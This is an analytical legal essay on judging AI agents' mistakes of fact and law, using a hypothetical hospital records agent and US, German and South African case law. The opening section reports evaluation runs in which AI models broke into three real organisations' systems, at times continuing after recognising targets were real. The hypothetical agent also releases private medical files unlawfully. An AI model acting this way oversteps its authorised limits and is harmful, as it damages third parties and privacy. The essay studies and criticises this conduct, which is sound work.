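Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real mistake of this kind. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. It published the findings on 30 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported.

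In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a computer in a fictional scenario. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. When the models reached real systems, they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

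Anthropic calls this belief "arguably" reasonable, and it was reasonable at the start. The statement came from the people running the test, who were in the best position to know. Such tests often include realistic details, so a convincing company website was only weak evidence against the belief. An ordinary person or a security expert would probably have started with the same assumption. But the evidence changed during the runs, and the three models responded differently.

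Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, as in fact it was, and wrote that its plan would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It went on to conclude that somebody had staged the environment, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and because the systems showed a date in 2026. Both inferences were poor even on the information the model had. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so it should expect later dates and unfamiliar names in the real world.

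It also never reconsidered its conclusion, despite further signs that it was wrong. The plan required it to sign up for outside services, and it went to great lengths to do so. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from this effort that the exercise had become real. When unexpected outside systems later responded to its actions, the model assumed that they were scripted too. By then its theory could explain any evidence, which was a good reason to distrust it.

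Opus 4.7 is harder to defend because in all four runs it eventually recognised that the system it had entered was real, and it carried on. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This amounts to believing that the company had agreed to the attack, rather than that nobody could get hurt, and nothing in the instructions supported that belief. Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic says that models which continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the individual runs attributes that reasoning to only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

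The third model, an internal research version, also treated real systems as simulated at first. It later noticed that the computer it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have.

The duty to check explains why the later beliefs were unreasonable. Suppose that breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning a test run. Continuing is then justified only if the chance that the target is real is below about one in a thousand. Mythos 5 had identified both the possibility and the stakes, and a few odd-looking details could not have justified that much confidence that the target was fake. If nobody was available to answer a question, it could have stopped. The January 2026 constitution covers almost exactly this situation. Under its guidance, when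 Claude meets obstacles in a long task, it should be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal and should consider what its actions would do if the situation were real.

Some laws would not require a mistaken belief to be reasonable. A rule that forbids only *knowing* unauthorised access would clear a model that sincerely thought it was attacking a simulation, even if it had reasoned badly. That argument could be made for Mythos 5. It is much weaker for Opus 4.7 after the model had recognised that its target was real. In the two runs with no reported belief that the company was a participant, there may have been no relevant mistake.

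These judgements rest mainly on Anthropic's description of its own models and on their written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from the newest model's better behaviour, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents by testing the internet connection beforehand or monitoring the runs. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had said clearly which systems they could target. Chagal-Feferkorn's proposal, reported in the workshop proceedings, is to judge the AI and its developer together and to expect less care of the developer the more reasonably the AI behaved. The incidents show a difficulty with this, because the models'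 first belief was reasonable largely because their developer had told them something false. The developer should not be held to a lower standard of care when its own careless statement made the AI's belief reasonable.

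## Judging a mistake about what the law requires

In variant (c) of the records case, the agent sends a patient's file to her brother because it thinks the law allows release to any relative. The agent had the facts right but the law wrong, so checking the facts more carefully would not have helped. Most legal systems excuse mistakes of law much less readily than mistakes of fact.

### The rule and the reasons for it

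The traditional rule is that ignorance of the law is no excuse, whether someone has never heard of a law or has read it and misunderstood it. The rule doesn't apply where a legal error removes the mental element, as it did for the tenant who thought the panels were his own. *Unexcused reasonable mistakes* (2015) finds the rule in most common-law and civil-law jurisdictions, but finds far more scholars attacking it than defending it. The critics mostly ask why a reasonable mistake about the law should not excuse someone. *Excusing Mistakes of Law* argues that courts are right to excuse some legal mistakes, and right to do so less readily than for factual ones.

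The best-known defence of the rule comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *Lecture II* of *The Common Law* (1881). Holmes accepted that many offenders could not have known they were breaking the law, but he thought excusing them would "encourage ignorance" where lawmakers want people to know the law and obey it. He acknowledged that the rule sacrifices the individual to the general good. He also rejected the gentler explanation that people have a separate duty to find out what the law is. Failing to look up a law is a much smaller wrong than knowingly breaking it, yet the punishment is the same.

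The seventeenth-century jurist John Selden gave an older defence of the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He said that everyone would plead ignorance and nobody could refute them. Holmes replied that a court could make defendants prove their ignorance, and that people would still refuse to accept the excuse even if they could see the ignorance for themselves.

Jerome Hall, a twentieth-century scholar of criminal law, based the rule on the authority of courts. As the textbook chapter *§ 13.01 General Principles* summarises his argument, laws are unavoidably vague and people could argue about their meaning forever, so officials, and courts in particular, have to settle it. If defendants were excused for misreading the law, it would mean whatever each of them thought it meant.

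Judge Bazelon criticised all three arguments in *United States v. Barker* (1975). The defendants were Watergate burglars who wanted to withdraw their guilty pleas. Bazelon agreed with his court that they could not, but seriously doubted the rule about mistakes of law. He said Hall seems to overlook the difference between a justification and an excuse. A court can excuse a defendant while ruling that he misread the law, so the law keeps its meaning. Bazelon argued against Holmes that punishment is unlikely to deter people who think their act is legal, and that convicting one person to influence others uses that person as a means to an end. He rejected Selden's argument for the reason Holmes had given.

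### An agent that can read every statute

Holmes's argument is stronger for AI agents than for people. A person cannot learn all the law that might apply to them, and many modern criminal statutes are so intricate that a careful reader can misunderstand them. An agent with access to a legal database can find the relevant rule in seconds. Bazelon's moral objection is also much weaker for agents, because a finding that an agent broke the law sends nobody to prison. Such a finding won't deter the agent, but it may deter its developer and the hospital. If ignorance counted as an excuse, the hospital could save money by leaving the agent without a legal database, and the agent's resulting breaches of the law would not be recorded as violations.

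But an agent that has read the rule can still misread it, and wider access to legal texts does little to prevent that. The hospital would have to test the agent on requests from relatives, or ask a lawyer to review its interpretation. A strict rule on mistakes of law gives the hospital a reason to do both.

Selden's worry takes a new form with language models, which can write a plausible legal argument in seconds for almost anything they have done. But an investigator can test the agent's claim in a way Selden could not, by rerunning the agent on the brother's request with the text of the records rule in its prompt. If it now refuses, it probably did not know the rule. If it still sends the file, it either misreads the rule or gives it too little weight, and varying the wording should help to show which. The difficulty of proof is therefore a reason to examine the agent's claims closely,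 but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

Hall's argument gains the most when applied to AI agents, because copies of one agent share a misreading just as they share a weakness for a particular lie. When human clerks read the rule on relatives differently, someone eventually notices that the answer depends on the clerk. The copies all give the same answer, so the error is harder to spot. If a thousand hospitals use the agent, its misreading is in practice the law of medical records until somebody sues. Bazelon replied to Hall that a court can excuse the defendant and still correct the reading, but this works only if a case about the reading reaches a court.

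Legal questions also need checking less often than factual ones. The records agent has to verify each caller separately, because one caller's honesty is no evidence of the next one's, but whether relatives may see a file is the same question every time. Suppose a wrongful release does 5 units of harm, there is a 20% chance that the agent's reading of the law is wrong, and a lawyer's opinion costs the equivalent of 50 units. For a single request, the expected harm is 1 unit, so the opinion isn't worth buying. For a thousand requests, the expected harm is 1,000 units, so it is. It may therefore be reasonable for a clerk who meets the question once in a career to guess, but not for the designers of a system that will answer it every day.

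### Laws the actor had no way of knowing

Even strict legal systems make exceptions for people who had no fair chance to learn the law. Under section 2.04(3) of the Model Penal Code, a person has a defence if they did not know of an enactment and the authorities had neither published it nor otherwise made it reasonably available.

An AI agent would rarely qualify for the defence. A statute that took effect after the agent's training data ended is still published, and if the agent relies on memory without checking for changes, the fault lies with it or its developer. The defence would have a better case if a town ordinance existed only in a binder at the town hall, where a resident could read it but the agent could not. Even then, the ordinance was reasonably available to the agent's principal, the hospital, which could have sent someone to read it. A drafter should say whether availability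 to the principal is enough to rule out the defence.

In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and protected a person from a law that the city had published. Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the chief of police. Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had a conviction for forgery. When police arrested her on suspicion of another offense, they found that she had never registered. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she did not know about the duty, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires proof that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty and still failed to register.

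The decision depends on several features of Lambert's case. She had only lived in a city, which wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether they had to register. When she found out about the duty, she had no chance to comply and avoid the penalty. The Court distinguished her case from those involving laws that regulate a business, where people should realize from the activity itself that rules may apply.

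Four justices dissented. Justice Frankfurter thought the majority's constitutional line between acting and failing to act made no sense as a matter of fairness. He pointed out that American law was full of offences that people could commit without knowing they were doing wrong, and he predicted that the decision would remain isolated. Later courts have mostly proved him right by reading *Lambert* narrowly.

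The records agent is not in Lambert's position, because it took an active step in a heavily regulated business. But a similar case could arise if a state passed a law requiring every AI agent that handles medical data to register. An agent that merely continued its existing work would then break the law by failing to register, as Lambert did. It would be fair to give the agent notice and a short time to comply before counting a violation, although an agent that can check for new laws every morning needs much less time than a person.

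### Credit for diligent inquiry

In some legal systems, a mistake about the law can be a defence if the person tried hard enough to learn the law. New Jersey's criminal code gives a defence to someone who diligently pursues all available means of finding out what an offence covers and concludes honestly and in good faith that their conduct is not an offence. The conclusion must also be one that a law-abiding and prudent person would have reached in the circumstances. The defendant must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard.

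The US territory of Guam has nearly the same provision, but with a lower burden of proof. Under Guam Code Annotated's *Specific Defenses Defined and Allowed*, the defendant need only show that the defence more likely than not applies. The provision also covers people who had never heard of the law, if they took all the care a prudent person would to find out about it. According to an official comment, the defence will fail in the great majority of cases where the act is obviously immoral and criminal. It is meant for new offences that legislators create for regulatory purposes. But it is not available for minor violations that carry only a fine, because those do not require fault. Many of the rules an office agent is likely to break may be of this kind.

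Germany reaches a similar result through the idea of guilt. Under section 17 of its Criminal Code, a person who did not realise that an act was unlawful is not guilty if the error was unavoidable; if it was avoidable, the court may reduce the sentence. The section adopts the approach of a 1952 Federal Court of Justice decision about a defence lawyer who threatened to abandon his client just before her trial unless she paid him. The court expected people to use all their powers of judgement to work out whether an act is lawful. German courts also expect them to ask someone qualified if they are in doubt, so few errors count as unavoidable.

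South Africa's highest court of appeal went much further in *S v De Blom* (1977). De Blom had taken foreign currency and her own jewellery out of the country without the permission that exchange-control rules required. She said she did not know she needed permission. The court did not believe her about the currency, since she was an experienced traveller, but it accepted that she might not have known about the jewellery and acquitted her on that charge. It held that an offence requiring intention also requires the person to know that the act is unlawful, so even an unreasonable mistake can lead to acquittal. The court added that, for offences requiring only negligence, people who enter a specialised field can be expected to keep up with its rules.

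For AI agents, the South African rule on intention would have the same drawback as the honest-belief standard for facts, because an agent that was worse at reading statutes would commit fewer violations. The court's remark about specialised fields is more useful. A hospital that deploys an agent to handle records puts it in such a field, so it is fair to expect the agent to know medical records law better than the general public does.

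New Jersey's defence is a better model, though it demands more of an agent than of a person. For a clerk on a night shift, "all means available" may be the staff handbook and a colleague. An agent may be able to search every statute, regulation and published judgment, read the regulator's guidance and leave a question for the hospital's lawyers in less time than the clerk needs to check the handbook. An agent that does none of this is not diligent, even if its reading of the rule is reasonable.

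### Police officers who misread the law

US constitutional law is more lenient toward police officers who make reasonable legal mistakes. According to the UNC School of Government (2014), *Heien v. North Carolina* began when an officer stopped a car because one of its two brake lights was out. The police searched the car with Heien's consent and found cocaine. A court later decided that state law required only one working brake light. Heien argued that the stop was illegal because he had broken no traffic law.

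The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) ruled against him by eight votes to one. The Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Court held that a stop based on an objectively reasonable mistake of law can itself be reasonable. The officer's misreading of the vehicle code was understandable. The code required "a stop lamp", which suggests that one is enough, but it also said that this lamp could be part of a unit with "other rear lamps", which suggests that a stop lamp is a rear lamp. Another section required all of a car's original rear lamps to work.

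According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, a dissenting judge in the state courts had called this kind of result fundamentally unfair, because citizens are held responsible for knowing the law while the police who enforce it may be ignorant of it. The Supreme Court answered that the maxim "ignorance of the law is no excuse" concerns punishment. A driver who misreads the vehicle code can still be fined, but the state can't impose a fine based on its own misreading. The maxim doesn't rule out a brief stop to investigate, because such a stop is not a punishment.

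This answer is only partly satisfying. Heien did go to prison because of a stop that had no basis in the traffic law, and a driver who reasonably misreads the same code gets no comparable benefit. The limits on the decision reduce the unfairness somewhat. The Court said that an officer gains no advantage from studying the law poorly. SCOTUSblog notes that Justice Kagan, in a separate opinion, would accept a mistake only about a "genuinely ambiguous" statute, one that a judge would find hard to interpret.

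A police force that used an AI agent to select cars for stops would have a weaker claim to this latitude. The Court allowed it partly because an officer in the field may suddenly face a situation that a statute does not clearly cover. An agent can read the whole vehicle code and the cases on it before it selects a car. It would also repeat a misreading across the state. O'Keefe and colleagues want the strictest requirements for agents that exercise government power, and a rule that gave those agents more room for legal error than private agents have would reverse that priority.

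*Heien* suggests a useful distinction between provisional and final steps. An agent that reasonably but wrongly thinks a request is illegal does little harm if it holds the request for an hour while it asks a lawyer. An agent that sends a file to the wrong person cannot get it back, so it needs to be surer of the law before it acts.

### When the law is unclear

Sometimes an agent can't find a clear answer however much it searches, because statutes conflict, courts disagree, or nobody has raised the question before. In its closing research agenda, *Law-Following AI* considers two ways for an agent to decide what to do in such cases.

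One option is for the agent to rely on its own judgement, reading the statutes and cases and acting on the interpretation it finds most convincing. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could sometimes lead an agent to conclusions that no lawyer would accept, and that an agent ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, a clever argument might convince an agent that medical privacy law is unconstitutional, and the agent might then release every file it holds. In other cases, the agent may find that the statutes and cases do not settle the question.

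Relying on the agent's own judgement also means choosing a method of interpretation for it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in the workshop proceedings whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who follows the words of a law, or a purposivist, who also looks to its aim. Suppose a statute requires a patient's consent "in writing" before her file is released, and a patient with paralysed hands consents on video. A strict textualist would refuse to release the file, and a purposivist would probably release it. Human judges disagree on such questions, and appeals make the disagreement public, but a developer that picks one method for its agent settles the question for everyone the agent deals with.

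The other approach is to predict how a court would rule, which ties the agent's conduct to a human authority. It has a precedent in Holmes, who once described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do. It also answers part of Hall's concern, because the agent treats the courts' reading as authoritative. If the agent finds the brother's argument persuasive but expects the state's highest court to reject it, the agent should refuse him.

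However, some laws will never come before a court. A finance agent in a government department might have to decide whether a payment fits the purpose for which the legislature voted the money, when nobody has the right to sue over it. The agent would then have to predict a ruling that no court will make, with few past judgments to learn from. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important practical limit on the approach.

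An agent could also predict the wrong thing. A ruling depends partly on the evidence, the judge and the skill of the lawyers, and a capable agent might be able to influence all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues say that it must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant a pardon, since these could change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. For the same reason, the agent should ignore the chance that nobody will sue. Otherwise it would be predicting penalties, as an AI henchman does.

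They use the "Erie guess" as a model. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it predicts how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge could not properly base that prediction on the state court's swing vote being easy to bribe. An agent could be restricted in the same way, so that it predicts what an honest court that knew all the facts would decide.

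Even a well-made prediction leaves the agent with a probability. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would allow a release, it would expect to break the law in four out of ten such cases. O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent may take an action it predicts may be unlawful. They answer "probably not 'never'" but do not propose a threshold. The threshold should depend on what the agent can do instead. 60% is far too low if the agent can ask a lawyer and wait until morning, but it may be high enough if an ambulance crew needs an answer now.

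Prediction also gives individual judges great power over agents. If every agent follows the latest ruling, one trial judge with unusual views could change how all of them behave at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should go first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases. A panel would make odd rulings less likely but would not help with the many questions on which no court has ruled.

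The agent needs both approaches. It should usually act on its prediction, because that leaves the final word to the courts. It should also work out its own reading and write down its reasons, because a forecast without reasons gives the patient nothing to contest. The workshop proceedings describe one format for such reasons, the argument graph, which sets out each step of a legal argument and the authority for it. An investigator who finds an error in the graph can correct it for every copy of the agent. If the agent's own reading and its prediction conflict, it should ask a human lawyer.

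### Readings found after the fact

O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell whether an agent tried in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or merely offered a rationalisation. The Supreme Court considered a human version of this problem in a case about pharmacy bills.

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for payment to the US government. Medicare and Medicaid, two public health-insurance programmes, limited what they paid for many drugs to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway sold drugs to many customers at a discount but reported their higher list prices. Whistleblowers produced evidence that the companies believed they should have reported the discounted prices. The companies replied that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it to mean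 the list price. The appeals court thought this was enough to defeat the whistleblowers' case, whatever the companies had believed at the time.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, and that the ambiguity of the phrase did not by itself prevent a finding that the companies knew their claims were false. The law firm Holland & Knight's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Rules on False Claims Act* (2023) explains that courts must look at the defendant's beliefs when it submitted the claim, not at "post hoc interpretations" that might have made the claim accurate. The Court reasoned, in a passage quoted in the court filing *Intervenors Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), that the Act is largely a fraud statute and follows the traditional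 rules on fraud.

The decision interprets one statute, but the distinction it draws is useful for any AI incident. Suppose the records agent wrote "relatives are not entitled to this" and sent the file anyway because the brother insisted. A month later, the hospital's lawyers find an obscure regulation that someone could read as allowing the release. Their reading may affect whether the release was legal. But if the release was illegal, their reading cannot show that the agent made an honest mistake, because the agent never read the law that way.

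*SuperValu* would protect an agent that acted on a reading it really held, but that later turned out to be wrong, from a charge of *knowingly* submitting a false claim, provided that the agent was not also reckless or deliberately ignorant. But a reading can be sincerely held and still be a bad one, so a standard for AI agents should require both that the agent held the reading when it acted and that the reading was reasonable.

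Asking the agent afterwards why the release was legal produces nearly worthless evidence, because it will give the best argument it can think of. The investigator should look for the rule it retrieved, the reading it recorded and any doubts it expressed before it sent the file. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model believed, but an explanation written before anyone complained is better evidence than one the model wrote in its own defence. A hospital can make this easier by having the agent record, for each kind of request, the rule it is applying and how sure it is.

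### How often AI systems get the law wrong

According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. GPT-5 also scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. This benchmark tests agents on Chinese law with 3,414 problems, from multiple-choice questions to case analyses, many of them from existing legal benchmarks and recent sittings of China's judicial exam. The agents could search for statutes and use other legal tools. A language model then checked everything each agent had written, including its intermediate steps, for 27 types of error. Nineteen were errors about the law or its application to the facts, such as citing a nonexistent statute, leaving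 out an exception or getting a deadline wrong. The other eight were errors in how the agent worked, such as misreading search results.

The best of the 18 agents, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the agents' correct responses still contained at least one substantive legal error. That figure ranged from 61% to 78% and varied little with model size or agent setup.

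These numbers come from a deliberately hard test, so they don't show how often an agent gets the law wrong in ordinary work. For the questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues gave each candidate question to six models four times and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. The count also treats a citation to the wrong paragraph the same as an invented statute, although only the second is likely to lead to an illegal act. A fairer measure of severity is the share of possible legal errors that an agent made, which was about 28% for the agent with the 89.0% figure. The results also may not carry over to countries where lawyers argue mainly from earlier judgments.

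The finding about correct answers is the most important one for law-following agents. An agent that reaches the right result from a mistaken understanding of the rule will pass an ordinary test and then fail when the facts change slightly. Suppose the records agent refuses a cousin because it believes that only siblings and parents may see a file. The refusal is lawful, so a developer who checks only outcomes will not notice the false belief, but the agent will unlawfully release the file the first time a brother asks.

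Zhou and colleagues also found that errors cluster. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about the available remedy appeared together 2.82 times as often as expected by chance. An investigator who finds that an agent has misread one part of a statute should therefore check its reading of the neighbouring parts.

None of these tests shows how often a given hospital's agent misreads the rules it works with. According to the proceedings, users of any benchmark should ask whether its questions resemble real ones, how subjective the right answers are, whether those answers stay right over time, and whether the questions have leaked into training data. A hospital could do better by testing its agent on a few hundred of its own past requests, using answers that a lawyer has checked. If the agent makes no errors in 500 independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts its true error rate below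 about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But legal errors are not independent. If those 500 requests raise only twenty different legal questions, the agent could still misread the law on a twenty-first, and that error could affect every request that raises it. The test should therefore cover as many different questions as possible, including rare ones.

### The brother's request

In variant (c), the investigator first establishes how the agent read the law when it sent the file. Suppose the log contains the line "family members may receive records" and no sign of doubt, and that in reruns the agent sends files to siblings, parents and cousins but refuses friends and employers. The best explanation is that the agent sincerely believed the law allowed it to release records to any relative.

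This belief is about the records rule itself, so it does not remove any element of the violation. Even if the rule forbids only *knowingly* releasing a file without consent, the agent knew that it had no consent. Under the traditional rule, the agent therefore broke the law. The result would be different only under an unusual law, like the tax offences in *Cheek*, under which people can be punished only if they know of the legal duty.

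The exceptions for lack of notice do not help the agent either, because the rule was public and sending out medical files should prompt anyone to ask what rules apply. Whether the agent could claim diligence depends on what it did before it acted.

Suppose first that the agent looked nothing up and relied on a general impression from its training. The idea may have come from a real rule. US privacy law, for example, lets hospitals share some information with relatives involved in a patient's care, if the patient has had a chance to object or the circumstances suggest that she would not object. An agent that remembers the rule but forgets the conditions has left out an exception, which is one of the errors that *LexAgentHallu* counts. It would fail New Jersey's test, and its mistake would count as easily avoidable under the German one.

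Now suppose the agent did look. It found the records rule and a separate statute that gives "next of kin" access to "health information", and two trial courts had disagreed about whether this includes the full file. It predicted that the state's highest court would allow the release, recorded its reasons and sent the file. A year later, that court ruled the other way. The agent's reading was reasonable and sincere. But the brother was in no hurry, and the agent could have asked the hospital's lawyers or the regulator before sending the file, which it could not take back. It would probably fail New Jersey's test as well, because it had not pursued all the means available.

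A drafter could reasonably treat an agent as having followed the law in a narrower set of cases, where the legal question was unsettled and the agent recorded a reasonable reading before acting and used every check that time allowed. If a court later rejected that reading, the release would still have been unlawful and the patient would keep any claim she has. The agent would also have to stop relying on the reading as soon as the court ruled. In variant (c) as first described, the rule is clear and the agent got it wrong, so it did not follow the law under any version of the test.

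## Judging reliance on an official statement of the law

In variant (d) of the records case, the agent again sends a patient's file to her brother, who has no right to it. This time it first asked the health regulator, which wrongly said that relatives may receive files. Under the traditional rule on ignorance of the law, this agent is judged no more favorably than the one in variant (c), which relied on its own misreading. Many legal systems now make an exception for people whom the state misled.

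### Why official advice is different

American courts once applied the traditional rule, that a mistake of law is no excuse, even to people who had relied on an official's statement of the law. In 1949 Maryland's highest court upheld the conviction of a minister who had advertised that he performed weddings, although he claimed that the local prosecutor had told him his sign was legal. Other courts found such results too harsh. *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision* (Chin, Fontaine and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1911 Missouri case in which a man named White left prison with pardon papers from the warden, who told him to go home and be a good citizen. White showed the papers to election officials, who said he could vote. The pardon had not restored that right, and a court convicted him of voting illegally. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, remarking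 that even trained judges often have great difficulty working out what the law is.

The legal scholar John Parry, whose argument Chin and colleagues adopt, argues that the usual reasons for rejecting mistakes of law are weak when a person has relied on an official's statement. A court can find out what the official said, which answers Selden's worry that nobody could disprove a claim of ignorance. A defence for people who follow official advice encourages them to ask for it, rather than to stay ignorant as Holmes feared. Hall wanted officials to settle what the law means, and a person who follows their advice is letting them do so. Chin and colleagues add a political reason. If relying on official assurances were no defence, a corrupt government could tell its opponents that something was legal and then imprison them for doing it.

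Fairness to the defendant matters less when the defendant is software, but the point about incentives applies fully to AI agents. If an agent is judged as harshly for a release the regulator approved as for one it merely guessed was legal, its developer gains nothing by teaching it to ask the regulator.

### Three Supreme Court cases

The U.S. Supreme Court turned this idea into a constitutional rule in 1959. Ohio's Un-American Activities Commission, a committee of state legislators, had questioned four people about suspected subversive activities. The chairman told them, or led them to believe, that they could refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. They refused, and one of them would not give his address. But an Ohio statute, which nobody on the Commission mentioned, protected witnesses before such committees from prosecution over their testimony, so they had no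 right to stay silent. Ohio's Supreme Court upheld their convictions because it presumed that they knew Ohio law.

In *Raley v. State of Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed all the convictions but one, on which the justices divided equally. The Court held that convicting citizens for using a privilege the state had clearly told them they had would be "an indefensible sort of entrapment" and would violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Wohlford notes in *A Defense by Any Other Name* that the Court did not find that the chairman had deliberately deceived the witnesses, so an honest error by an official is enough. Lawyers now call this defence "entrapment by estoppel", after the rule of estoppel, which stops someone from going back on their word.

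*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) extended the rule to a police chief's spoken instructions. Cox led about 2,000 people to a courthouse in Baton Rouge to protest the arrest of students who had picketed segregated lunch counters. The police chief told him to keep the crowd on the west side of the street, 101 feet from the courthouse, and he did. After Cox said something that offended the authorities, they ordered the protesters to leave. Prosecutors charged him with picketing "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the chief had in effect told him that the far side of the street was not "near". The order to leave did not end his protection, because the police had given it for a reason that violated his freedom of speech.

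Both cases involved constitutional rights, which left open whether the rule also covered ordinary business. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973). The company was discharging waste into the Monongahela River, and an 1899 statute prohibited putting refuse into navigable waters. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long read it as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Justice Department prosecuted the company anyway, and the trial judge refused to let it prove that it had relied on the Corps's regulations.

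The Supreme Court decided that the Corps was wrong and that the statute covered all such waste, so the company had broken the law. But the Court sent the case back to determine whether the Corps had affirmatively misled the company, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973).

Two justices thought no court could find the company's reliance reasonable, because earlier Supreme Court decisions already pointed the other way. But Chin and colleagues infer from the majority's willingness to hear the defence that private citizens need not know the law better than the officials who administer it. They also note that lower courts had treated the offence as one of strict liability. The defence can therefore apply even to the minor regulatory offences that an office agent is most likely to commit. Guam's defence for people who research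 the law themselves does not cover those offences.

### The Model Penal Code's version

The American Law Institute drafted its own defence in 1955, before *Raley*. Under section 2.04(3)(b) of the Model Penal Code, a person who believes an act is legal has a defence if they reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be invalid or erroneous. The Code recognises four sources for such a statement.

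| Source of the official statement | Example for the records agent |
|---|---|
| A statute or other enactment | A statute lets siblings see files, and a court later strikes it down. |
| A judicial decision, opinion or judgment | A court rules that siblings may see files, and a higher court later overrules it. |
| An administrative order or grant of permission | The regulator grants the hospital a permit to share files with siblings, and a court later annuls it. |
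| An official interpretation by the officer or body legally responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law | The regulator writes that the records rule allows release to siblings, and a court later disagrees. |

This defence requires the official statement itself to be wrong. Marrero, the prison guard with the pistol, invoked New York's version of it and lost because the statute he had misread was valid. An agent that misreads correct guidance from a regulator is in the same position.

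By 2014, according to Chin and colleagues, nine states had adopted the Code's provision almost word for word and nine more had adopted modified versions. They object that the Code treats the defence as a policy that legislators may restrict, although the Supreme Court has since made it a constitutional right. Colorado, New Hampshire, Texas and Utah require the official's statement to be in writing, but the officials in *Raley* and *Cox* gave their advice orally. North Dakota's courts deny the defence for strict-liability offences. Louisiana's statute covers only acts of the legislature and certain judgments of a court of last resort, so a court there refused the defence to a man who had relied on a letter from the corrections department and the state police.

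Two Utah cases show how this can hurt a defendant. In one, a bail bondsman said that a deputy county attorney had told him he could arrest a client who had not paid. The state charged him with kidnapping, and the appeals court rejected his defence because the advice was not in writing. A year earlier, the same court had allowed the owners of a sexually oriented business to rely on a spoken understanding with city officials. One judge joined both opinions. Unlike the bondsman, who had invoked only the statute, the owners had invoked the Constitution.

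Chin and colleagues are right that a state cannot offer less protection than the Constitution requires. A standard for AI agents can still require written advice, because the constitutional rule concerns criminal convictions, which an agent does not face. An agent can also easily ask for written confirmation, unlike a protester facing a police chief.

### The Ninth Circuit's five requirements

Federal law has no statute on the defence, so the federal appeals courts have worked out its details. The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment by Estoppel Defense*, a model jury instruction from the court that covers the western states, requires a defendant to prove five things:

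1. The official or agent who gave the mistaken advice had the power to give it.
2. The official knew all the relevant facts.
3. The official affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible.
4. The defendant relied on the advice.
5. The reliance was reasonable.

The advice must also come from the government that is prosecuting. In most courts, a state official's assurance is no defence to a federal charge. The Ninth Circuit treats licensed gun dealers as federal agents when they advise customers about gun purchases, but other appeals courts have mostly disagreed. The Ninth Circuit applied this view to Abdulraouf Batterjee, a foreign worker who bought a pistol in Phoenix in 2001. A 1998 change in the law had barred people with his type of visa from having guns, but the official form he completed was out of date. The dealer checked his papers and told him the purchase was legal.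 The court reversed his conviction because he had no reason to inquire further.

Vague advice is not enough to make reliance reasonable. In another case, a federal official had told a man who ran a marijuana dispensary that it was up to cities and counties to decide how to handle the matter. The court held that this was not permission. Reliance is reasonable if a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice as true and seen no need to ask more questions.

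The Ninth Circuit acknowledges that none of its decisions clearly settles how strong the defendant's proof must be. The instruction and the Model Penal Code both use the ordinary civil standard, which requires the defendant to show that the defence is more likely true than not. Nebraska requires the prosecution to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. For AI incidents, the burden should fall on whoever deployed the agent, such as a hospital, because the deployer has the logs that show what the agent asked and what it left out.

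### Authority that is only apparent

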